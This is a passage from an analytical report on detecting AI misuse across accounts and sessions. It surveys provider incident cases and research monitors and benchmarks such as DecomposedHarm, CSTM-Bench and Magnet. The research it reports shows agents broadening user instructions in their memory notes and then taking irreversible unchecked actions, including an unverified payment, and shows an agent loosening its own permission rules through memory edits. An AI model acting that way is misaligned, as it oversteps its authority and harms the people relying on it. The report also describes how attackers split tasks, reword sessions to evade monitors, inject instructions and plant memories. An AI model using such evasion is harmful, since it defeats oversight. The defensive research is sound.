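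By contrast, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau left plenty of evidence in one account. The buyer asked for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, requests that Anthropic describes as individually mundane. But the buyer also used Claude to write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that retained information from the briefings would have recognized the purpose of the price quotes.

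The best argument for keeping a record of past requests is the case of an Iranian developer who worked on surveillance malware through free accounts in 16 separate single-user organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A record of the refusals would have been a good reason to flag those pieces, but only if the monitor could link them to the same person.

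Using many accounts does not necessarily hide a goal, though. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news, with a program that had "fake news" in its name and requested the same number of headlines and stories each time. Any one of those accounts would probably have been enough to reveal the aim. Linking them still mattered because otherwise the operator could have carried on with the other 28.

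The case of a team in northern Yemen shows how far a weapons project can get when misuse is detected late. Anthropic says that the team divided its work on missile guidance software so that no single session revealed its full intent. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the team still test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the team, it had also built simulation software that did not depend on Claude.

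### What providers say they look for

OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that much of the threatening activity it sees falls into a gray zone, where a request to translate a text, modify some code or build a website could be innocent or part of an attack. It therefore focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This is the most direct statement by a provider that single requests are often not enough to detect misuse.

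In one of OpenAI's examples, a Russian-speaking malware developer returned to the same code in different conversations and from several accounts. OpenAI took this as a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. This pattern is close to goal continuity. In another example, each account in a Korean-language group seemed to have its own specialty, such as converting browser extensions, and many were active during the same narrow periods. Any one account's history might have looked like that of a programmer with a limited range of interests. The shared timing, which has nothing to do with goals, helped to reveal the group.

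Some of the decisive evidence came from outside the conversations. OpenAI saw the Russian-speaking users posting evidence of their activities in a criminal group's Telegram channel. In a Chinese-language phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a link can be stronger evidence than an inference about goals, because nobody has to guess the purpose of an ambiguous request. OpenAI does not say how much of this work is automated and how much investigators do.

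Anthropic's broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

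The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques (the median was 16), while several low-risk accounts used even more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group differed from other accounts in how it used an agent to chain techniques into a single operation.

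This supports the idea behind goal tracking, since a list of what someone asked for leaves out how the requests fit together. But the score of 100 is not independent evidence, because it partly reflects the judgment of investigators who had already studied the campaign closely. Chaining is also not a sign of malice in itself, since any capable agent chains many steps together when it does a long job for an honest customer. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was developing detection signals for multistep autonomous activity, and those signals will have to distinguish malicious chaining from legitimate work.

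The study also does not report how often a goal can be seen only by looking at several accounts together. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, which is accurate only if each person had a single account. Their method would count the fake-news operator in Bangladesh, who used 29 accounts, as 29 people.

### Which cases get published

All 832 accounts belonged to people whom Anthropic had caught and banned. The sample can't be used to measure a monitor's recall, because it excludes the misuse that Anthropic missed, or its false-positive rate, because it excludes innocent users. The researchers also included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. The September 2026 report is even more selective, since Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse".

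This selection can easily make it seem that misuse leaves a long, recognizable trail. For example, a provider might face 100 campaigns that leave such a trail and 100 that leave only faint traces. If it catches 60 of the first kind and 5 of the second, 92% of the campaigns it can write about will have left a long trail, although the true share is half. The two espionage campaigns were large, busy and persistent. These traits may be typical of agent misuse, or Anthropic may have found the campaigns because of them.

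The same problem affects trends. In the 832-account study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The increase may mean that attackers became more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The selection of cases for publication can also make providers look worse than they are. An attack that a classifier stops on its first day gives a provider little to write about, so published cases tend to be ones in which the operators had time to do something interesting. The harm that both espionage campaigns did before the bans therefore doesn't show that detection usually comes too late. Anthropic says it caught one commercial surveillance platform at the pilot stage, for example, and several propaganda operations before they had built an audience.

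Outside tips show some of what a provider's own monitoring can miss. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. The user had been producing material every day for a radio station. Anthropic also found a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI reported that someone OpenAI had dealt with before was active again. Nobody knows how many similar operations have continued because no outsider noticed them.

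## Agent memory as evidence of what a user wants

The two hacking groups that Anthropic described kept notes that let their agents resume an attack, and one group's notes included stolen credentials. Ordinary customers' agents now keep notes too, mostly about things like unfinished reports and coding conventions. A monitor could read an agent's notes to learn what the user has been working toward. But agents write these notes to be helpful, not to record a user's intentions, and in many products the user can rewrite them.

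### What agents store and who controls it

In Anthropic's chat app, Claude saves what it learns as a list of topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these cover the user's role, projects, ongoing work and preferences, and the people and places in their life. By default, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It never saves criminal history, immigration status, government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists a wider range of sources, which can include past chats, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail.

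Programming agents mostly remember projects. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts a session by loading the user's written instructions and Claude's own notes on things like build commands and lessons from debugging. OpenAI's Codex turns earlier conversations into summaries with supporting evidence. It removes secrets from the notes it generates, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. OpenClaw, a personal agent, has separate files for long-term memories, core instructions, tool habits, the user's profile and the agent's own identity, among others, according to *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

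| Memory | Where the notes are | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Anthropic's servers | The user can edit, delete, pause or reset them |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's servers | The user can correct or delete them, or switch memory off |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | The user can edit or delete the files, or switch off Claude's own notes |
| Codex | The user's computer | The user must first switch memory on, and can then exclude any conversation |
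| Anthropic's hosted agents | Anthropic's servers | The developer can edit or delete them, or stop the agent from changing them |

An investigator gets the best history from the hosted agents. Each change to a note creates a new version showing who changed what and when, and deleting the note does not delete its versions. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. A developer can remove the text of an old version without removing the record of who made the change and when, but deleting the whole store removes both the text and the record.

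The Claude app offers much less. A company's account owners can export an employee's memories but can't open them in the app, and Anthropic does not log the employee's edits. An exported note might therefore be Claude's original wording or a recent edit by the employee.

A provider's server logs contain the actual prompts and responses, which the user cannot rewrite, whereas a memory contains what the agent saved as likely to be useful later. One can outlast the other. Deleting a conversation in the Claude app does not delete the memories that came from it. An incognito chat never enters Claude's memory or the user's visible history, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says the company retains it for 30 days by default. When a user deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.

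### Why memory might reveal a goal

Isak and Dressman call memory an easy place to check for misuse, although they leave memory systems out of Magnet. Memory is easy to check partly because it is short. Three weeks of the salesperson's requests could fill hundreds of pages, but the agent might reduce them to one line: "Preparing to introduce customers to a new consulting firm." That line connects Monday's search for contracts with Friday's letter, and a reviewer can read it in seconds.

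Probably the best argument for using memory is that it can also link sessions without requiring the provider to store anything more. A monitor can read the notes an agent loads, as it could have in the resumed break-ins. For example, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's main notes file, whichever is shorter, into every session. So even under zero data retention, a monitor that judges only the current session could see a summary of earlier ones.

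An agent with memory might also recognize the overall aim of a user's requests by itself. An independent developer tested this in a small experiment posted on an online forum, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The experiment used twenty tasks of three steps each, ten with a harmful overall aim and ten with an innocent one, such as building a software feature. One version of the agent handled each step with no knowledge of the others. The other wrote a short record after each step and read it before the next. The record contained the user's stated intent, the agent's own guess at their intent, and a risk score of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 meant the agent should refuse.

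The record raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on the harmful tasks by about 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would have refused without it, but the record led it to refuse earlier in about 20% of cases. The developer found no harm to the innocent tasks.

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The result for innocent tasks is also weak evidence, since an agent that wrongly refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten. The developer built the harmful tasks from standalone attack requests in an existing safety test, so the separate steps may have looked more suspicious than those of a carefully divided task. The record was also plain text, so anyone running the agent could have edited it.

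OpenAI uses a similar idea for a different kind of risk. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter if someone is at risk of suicide, self-harm or hurting others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from personal memory. Users probably can't avoid them by turning memory off, because OpenAI says this setting does not affect limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

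In OpenAI's tests of dangers that emerged over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remained. OpenAI also trained the model to use context more carefully, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

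Occasional errors are tolerable here because a wrong note usually leads only to a more cautious answer. They would matter far more if OpenAI used the notes to ban people. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but a hacker has more reason than a person in distress to avoid incriminating statements.

### When harmless memories excuse a harmful request

The forum experiment and OpenAI's system both use notes that a model wrote specifically to assess risk. Ordinary memories can instead make risk harder to assess. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a test of how harmless personal memories change an agent's response to harmful requests.

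The researchers started with the conversation histories of ten fictional users about everyday subjects such as hobbies, work and future plans. Agents built from five models and five memory systems stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each request. The harmful requests came from existing safety tests and covered eight areas, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. The researchers also gave the same requests to each model without memories, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers.

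| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory (range across the five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

All 25 combinations of model and memory system gave harmful answers more often with memory than without. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. It was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate of harmful answers started low and rose by about 22 percentage points.

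Guo and colleagues call the problem "intent legitimation", meaning that a memory suggests an innocent reason for a request that the agent should refuse. In one case, an agent had a memory that the user liked hiking and treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

Two further tests support this explanation. The researchers added conversations about themes such as depression or money trouble to the histories, and harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. They also rewrote harmful requests to fit each user's life. Without memories, the rewritten requests succeeded about as often as the originals, but with memories they succeeded much more often. The effect was largest for a character who had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

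One simple fix was to have the agent, before answering, identify memories that might make the request seem legitimate and add a reminder not to use personal information to justify it. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and three memory systems, this reduced harmful answers by about 27% on average, but one of the memory systems became about 19% worse at answering ordinary questions about the user's past.

PS-Bench tested chat assistants without tools on single questions, and its models are well behind today's best, so the exact percentages may not hold for current agents. It also didn't test monitors. But monitors are often language models too, and a memory that makes an agent more likely to help could also make a monitor less likely to raise an alarm. A provider that lets a monitor read personal memories should test for this effect.

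### Whose goal the note records

Agents often record a user's instructions as broader than they were. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent later wrote a note for future sessions. One note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers compared 599 notes with the instructions on a five-level scale and found that 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

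In another version, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Depending on the model, between 77% and 99% of the resulting notes recorded this as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to the current task. This would mislead a monitor that searched the notes for persistent goals. It would usually find one, even though the user had asked for speed only once, for a single task.

Liang and colleagues define the error in terms of scope. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the user's original instruction applies, and sc(*m*) the situations that the note covers. The note is too broad if

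sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅,

which means that it covers at least one situation that the instruction did not. The agent added whatever lies in that difference, so a monitor should not treat it as evidence about the user.

The notes also changed what the agents did later. In simulated high-stakes tasks without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took an irreversible action without the necessary check. With notes from the coding chores, it did so in 66–81% of cases. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. An investigator might find both a harmful action and a note that seemed to authorize it, even though the user had agreed only to an unsupervised file clean-up.

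Agents usually acted unsafely less often when given the original transcript instead of a note. This suggests that agents leave important context out of their notes, and an investigator will need that context too. Reading the notes more carefully is not enough, because how broadly they were worded did not consistently predict how unsafely an agent would act.

Xu and colleagues found a similar drift in simulated 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw. Without any attacker, routine requests led the agent to edit its memory in ways that loosened its rules on asking permission, using tools or acting alone. The researchers built an auditor that checked each edit and reversed the risky ones. In its most thorough form, it missed about 5% of risky edits, but it also reversed between 49% and 61% of harmless ones. Asking the user to confirm an edit, as the researchers suggest, would limit the harm from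 such mistakes, but a similar false-positive rate would be unacceptable in a system used to accuse people of misuse.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can also cause an agent to store false memories about its user, so a malicious note may not reflect anything the user wants.

A lack of suspicious memories doesn't prove that a user is harmless, because a careful attacker can turn memory off or delete the notes. Having no memories isn't grounds for suspicion either, because some people turn memory off for privacy and others never turn it on. It is off by default in Codex and in Claude's business plans.

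### How much weight a memory entry can bear

A suspicious note is a good reason to look more closely at an account, but it is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose again that 10 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belong to people misusing the service. A monitor finds a suspicious note in 4 of those 10 accounts and in 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. Only 4 of the 104 accounts with such a note, or about 4%, belong to people misusing the service.

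Now suppose the monitor also checks tool results for stolen data, and finds something that looks like it in half of the misuse accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. If this sign is independent of the notes, about 2 misuse accounts and 1 innocent account will have both. Two in three of the accounts still under suspicion are then real cases, which is enough to justify a careful investigation but not an automatic ban.

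The second sign helps so much only because it is independent of the first. A note and the conversation it summarizes are one piece of evidence, so an aim that appears in both should count only once. An investigator should still read the conversation, because it can show that the agent exaggerated or misunderstood what the user said. If the product keeps old versions of a note, an investigator can use them to find the session in which the note first appeared, but not to determine whether the user asked for it.

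A note that excuses suspicious work should carry very little weight until someone outside the conversation confirms it. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security testers, and anyone can write the same claim into an instruction file. A note that incriminates the user is somewhat stronger evidence, since people have little reason to falsely incriminate themselves, but the agent may have overstated the user's aim or an outsider may have planted the note.

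The best corroboration comes from facts that neither the user nor the agent wrote into memory, such as those that would settle the salesperson's case. The AI provider usually can't check these facts, so it has less reason than an employer to act on the same note.

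## Monitors that read a user's history of requests

An agent's notes can misstate what its user wanted, so a monitor may do better to read the user's actual requests. But there may be thousands of them. A full history takes a lot of computing to reread and is mostly ordinary work, while a shorter version may leave out a request that looked harmless when it arrived but mattered later. Researchers have tested monitors on one conversation, on hundreds of questions from one account, and on a few dozen sessions.

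### One conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose memory covers only a single conversation. The researchers tested it on DecomposedHarm, their collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, question-answering systems and image generators. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts, and these versions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

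The monitor is an inexpensive language model that runs alongside the agent. After each new request, it judges all the requests so far together. If the salesperson from the earlier example made all three requests in one conversation, the monitor would judge the folder search alone, then the search with the spreadsheet, then both with the letter. In one version, which is among the field's most direct attempts to infer a user's goal, the model lists up to five guesses about the goal, estimates the probability of harm for each, and reports the highest probability.

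Chen and colleagues report a defense success rate of 93%. Their monitor outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to recognize unsafe text. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. They conclude that guarding against this kind of attack is "surprisingly easy".

Pramod and colleagues later retested the monitor's prompts on newer models. They turned DecomposedHarm's agent tasks into 1,164 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones, and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. These are some of the results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor:

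| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's latest action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| All requests and tool results (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | Whether the user has a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behavior is | 93% | 50% |

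The "right time" is between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal.

The first two monitors differ mainly in how much they read, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of what history adds. Including history raised recall from 78% to 94%, and a second model showed a similar gain. But 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time. If splitting the tasks had completely hidden their purpose, that monitor would have caught only about 10% of the harmful conversations, the same share it flagged among the harmless ones, so many of the steps must have looked suspicious by themselves. Attacks like these may be much easier to defend against than a carefully divided task.

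Chen and colleagues' basic prompt had high recall but usually raised the alarm too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. Pramod's group inspected 21 early flags from their monitors and found that many were on preparatory steps. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to the flag was harmful.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Chen and colleagues wrote nine versions, four of which include worked examples. With those four, Gemma 4 gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit.

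Mixing in unrelated tasks had little effect on detection. Chen and colleagues found that their monitor remained robust when they added random tasks. Pramod's group inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lowered recall by 1 to 5 percentage points. But at that rate, harmful requests still outnumber the added ones by about two to one, whereas they might be one in a thousand in an account that someone also uses for months of real work.

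### Hundreds of questions from one account

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested much heavier dilution than this. The test questions in their collection, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, must meet three requirements.

First, weak models must be unable to answer the question. Anyone can download a weak model, remove its safety training and run it privately. If that model can answer, an attacker gains nothing from a provider's stronger model, and the provider has nothing to detect. Second, strong models must refuse the question when someone asks it directly. Otherwise the attacker has no reason to split it up. Many existing questions fail this requirement. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. Third, strong models without strict safety training must be able to answer the question, which shows that refusal is the only obstacle.

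Few questions meet all three requirements. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates by making existing questions more dangerous. Several strong, permissive models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, Claude refused 1,227 of those, and only 50 remained after the researchers removed questions that weak models could answer. These 50 concern biology, and the researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity. They relied on agreement among models instead of verified answers, so some of the answers may be wrong.

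The group measures the benefit to an attacker as "misuse uplift". For a set of tasks *T*, this is

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help and *r*_weak is the share that a weak model completes alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. When the researchers split the questions and had a weak model combine the answers, the share rose to between 45% and 51%, depending on the method. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, which is 25% with four choices, so the uplift was roughly 20 to 26 percentage points.

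This measure depends on which models people can download. Qwen3-235B, a stronger downloadable model, answered 73% of the questions alone and 73% with GPT-5's help, so its uplift was zero. Benchmarks of this kind need new questions as downloadable models improve.

To measure detectability, the researchers split both the refused questions and similar questions that models answer freely, then tested whether a detector could tell which kind of question each part came from. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the test prompts raised this to 0.76. It did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying, with an AUC of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after. A jailbreak still contains the harmful request, which may be missing from a part of a split question.

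The stateful defense adds a small memory for each account:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each new prompt for harmfulness.
2. The system keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. A language model reads these prompts, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If so, the system denies the user's later requests.

The test used simulated accounts with 10 to 400 past prompts. With Meta's Llama-3-70B as the final judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a judge that can interpret 30 prompts together.

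A simpler memory that kept only the most recent prompts worked when at least one prompt in ten was harmful, but it failed when harmful prompts were rarer because newer innocent prompts pushed them out. The memory of suspicious prompts performed much better at these lower rates. In one comparison, with each detector set to a recall of 90%, one prompt in ten was harmful, and 16% of alarms were correct for the detector that judged single prompts, compared with 19% for the one that used the memory of suspicious prompts. When one prompt in a thousand was harmful, the figures were 0.3% and 14%.

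More than four in five of the memory's alarms were still wrong, and the share would probably be higher in real traffic, where harmful users are rarer. (The researchers list this share under the heading "FPR", but it is not a false-positive rate.)

The memory also works only if the scoring model tends to rate harmful prompts as more harmful than innocent ones. Suppose an account has sent 400 prompts, 4 of them harmful, and the scoring model has an AUC of 0.76, which Llama Guard reached after training. If both kinds of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, each harmful prompt has about a one-in-three chance of being among the top 30. The memory would then hold at least one of the four about 80% of the time. But a judge needs at least two parts of a split task to notice that they fit together, and the memory would hold two or more only about 40% of the time.

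The test doesn't show whether the judge can recognize a persistent goal, because the researchers assembled each simulated history by sampling prompts at random, so the prompts didn't belong to a single project. The AUC of 0.86 shows only that suspicious prompts add up to stronger evidence against a user, which is still useful. The defense also analyzes only one account at a time, unlike the later system from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, which clusters related activity across accounts.

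### Dozens of sessions

Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench (Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark), spreads each attack over separate sessions in a deliberate order. Each simulated agent has one of seven jobs, such as customer support or software deployment, and written rules about what it may do. The monitor must decide whether a series of sessions breaks those rules.

Each of the benchmark's two sets contains 26 attacks, each of a different type, and 28 innocent cases. Half of the innocent cases resemble attacks. In some, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In others, two agents working in parallel each receive half of an instruction.

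Not all of the attacks are misuse. Some are closer to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Azarafrooz does not sort the attacks this way, but their descriptions suggest a rough division:

| Who seems to be responsible | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A malicious user (10) | Stealing data in stages; disguising secrets as ordinary summaries; piecing together secrets from many harmless questions; collecting passwords; claiming more and more authority; spreading an attack over time; hiding one harmful request among many routine ones; changing identity between sessions; wearing down the agent's rules; financial fraud |
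| An outsider (7) | Instructions hidden in images; planted memories; remote control through memory; self-copying attacks; instructions sent through workplace software; tampered software components; poisoned documents |
| Either, or several agents (9) | Instructions delivered in fragments; weakening rules across agents; coordinated sessions; manipulated tools; attacks through coding assistants; movement between applications; changes to an agent's persona; tasks passed to sub-agents; collusion between agents |

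The distinction matters because a user whose agent falls for a hidden instruction is a victim, and because it affects which monitor works. Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor judging the content of a whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection. The monitor reacted to hidden instructions even in the innocent conversations, where the agent ignored them. Asking it to judge the agent's actions instead raised the AUC to 0.985 on prompt injection and barely changed the result on split tasks. In CSTM-Bench, even the outsiders' attacks arrive as user messages, so its results can't show whether a monitor would blame the right person.

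Azarafrooz compared three monitors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The first judges each session separately and flags the series if any session breaks the rules. The second reads every message from every session in chronological order. The third reads only the contents of a memory limited to 50 entries.

The memory compares each message with the agent's job. For each of the seven jobs, a language model writes example sentences that obey or break the rules. Another model turns the sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If *μ* is the average embedding of the rule-abiding examples and Σ describes how they vary, a new message with embedding *x* gets a surprise score and a weight:

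*s*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

*w*(*x*) = max(0, *s*(*x*) − *τ*).

The threshold *τ* is set so that 90% of the rule-abiding examples fall below it. The memory stores every message with a nonzero weight. If it exceeds 50 entries, it merges two similar entries, and the judge sees only the original text of the one with the higher weight. The judge reads the entries in order of weight, most surprising first.

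In the original set of attacks, at least one session usually looked suspicious by itself. For the second set, Azarafrooz had another model reword the flagged sessions to get them past the first monitor while keeping concrete details such as file names. This succeeded for 12 of the 26 attacks.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary innocent cases flagged | Attack-like innocent cases flagged |
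|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The rewording caused the full-history monitor's large drop, from 23 to 13, since the histories did not get longer. CSTM-Bench does not measure recall at different history lengths. The best evidence that a long history can lower recall is that the full-history monitor missed three original attacks that were visible in single sessions. Even the longest case filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so the monitor had not run out of space. More likely, the innocent sessions made the series as a whole look routine. The same thing seems to have happened in six of the reworded attacks, where the first monitor still flagged at least one session but the full-history monitor accepted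 the whole series.

Reading across sessions did reveal some attacks that were not visible in any single session. The full-history monitor caught 5 of the 12 reworded attacks that the first monitor missed, including one that collected passwords in stages. The rewording had made each session of that attack look acceptable, but the remaining details still formed a pattern.

The bounded memory did best overall. It had room for 50 messages and each attack contained only 22 to 40, so it never had to merge or discard an entry for lack of space. Its advantage must therefore have come from ignoring unsurprising messages, from putting the most surprising ones first, or from the different instructions that Azarafrooz gave the judge for this monitor. The test doesn't show which of these mattered, or how well the memory would work with thousands of messages.

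The numbers are also small. Among the reworded attacks, the bounded-memory monitor caught seven that the full-history monitor missed, and missed one that the full-history monitor caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Only ten attacks seem to involve a malicious user, which is too few to rank the monitors for detecting misuse. Of those ten, the bounded-memory monitor caught seven, the separate-sessions monitor six and the full-history monitor five.

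CSTM-Bench combines detection and running costs in one score:

CSTM = 0.7 × *F*₁ + 0.3 × *S*.

Here *F*₁ is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. (Azarafrooz calls that share "precision", but it is 1 minus the false-positive rate.) *F*₁ is high only when both are high, and it is zero if the monitor flags everyone or no one. *S* is serving stability, the share of the memory's ordered list, counting from the top, that stays unchanged from one check to the next. Stability matters because a model can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. If a new message goes to the top of the list, the model has to process everything below it again.

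On the original attacks, the bounded memory had the better *F*₁, at 0.93 against 0.81 for the full history. But its list changed often, which gave it an *S* of 0.44. The full-history monitor has no such list, so it automatically received an *S* of 1, and its overall score was higher, at 0.87 against 0.78. An *S* of 1 is somewhat reasonable, because adding messages to the end of a log leaves its beginning unchanged, but *S* ignores the log's growing length. Anyone comparing detectors should look at recall and false alarms separately.

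The score is also meant to reward detection before the final harmful act. But the full-history monitor gives one verdict after reading the whole history, and the bounded memory presents messages to the judge out of order. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether either would have detected the misuse in time.

### Full history or summary

Rereading a growing history gets expensive quickly. If a conversation has *N* messages of *ℓ* tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes

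*ℓ* + 2*ℓ* + … + *Nℓ* = *ℓN*(*N* + 1)/2

tokens. For 30 messages of 500 tokens, that is 232,500 tokens, compared with 15,000 for reading each message once. For 300 messages, it is about 22.6 million compared with 150,000. Reusing earlier computation lowers the bill, as does a cheaper model. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, even a model with 2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, had an AUC of 0.94 when it read whole conversations from DecomposedHarm. But a cheaper model does not remove the innocent material that seems to have misled the full-history monitor in CSTM-Bench.

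A summary reduces both the cost and the noise, but someone has to choose what goes into it. Pramod's group also describe split tasks in terms of probability, which shows why this is hard. Let *h* be the harmful goal and *m*ₜ the latest message. Then

P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0, but P(*h* | *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ) → 1.

The message alone gives almost no evidence of the user's goal, even though the whole history makes that goal nearly certain. Both memories select what to keep based on each message alone, so the selection depends on something close to the probability of the goal given that single message. That probability is near zero for every part of a well-divided task.

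The salesperson's search for customer contracts on Monday is ordinary work, so the bounded memory in CSTM-Bench would probably never store it. The memory of 30 suspicious prompts would store it at first but drop it once 30 prompts with higher scores had arrived. When the salesperson asks for the letter on Friday, the monitor may no longer have the search that would help explain that request.

A monitor can instead keep the whole history and select from it again at each check. In the quote-based monitor from Pramod's tests, one model call reads the whole conversation and picks out at least five relevant passages, and another judges only those passages. The first call can pick out Monday's search as relevant because it also reads Friday's letter. This monitor had the best timing with Gemma 4, but with another model its recall was 86%, compared with 95% for a monitor that judged the agent's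 actions using the whole conversation. It also doesn't reduce the amount of history that must be stored or read, since the first call needs all of it every time.

Another problem with a summary is that it records the monitor's assessment of a conversation, which may be wrong. Isak and Dressman object to summaries and designed Magnet to instead track what a user has obtained.

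## Magnet: counting what a user has obtained instead of judging intent

Any summary of a user's history leaves something out, and Isak and Dressman argue that nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking detail will matter later. Their detector, Magnet, uses a checklist instead of a summary. Experts list the components an attack would require, and Magnet checks off each one when the user obtains it, in any session. It looks for users who have the components for something harmful, regardless of their stated purpose.

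### The case for watching outputs

A user can make a sensitive question look more innocent by saying it is for a class project, and still get the same answer. Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor that relies on intent therefore has a single weak point, whereas what the model wrote and what its tools did are harder to disguise.

The idea predates the Magnet paper. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that defenders should consider what a user could piece together from a model's responses, as well as whether any one response is dangerous. They also warned that proper defenses of this kind will inevitably make models less useful to innocent people.

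Some evidence suggests that looking at what an agent does helps. The monitor from Pramod and colleagues that judged the agent's latest action from the whole conversation timed its first flag correctly in 43% of decomposition attacks. A version that judged the tasks as a whole had about the same recall but flagged at the right time in only 17%.

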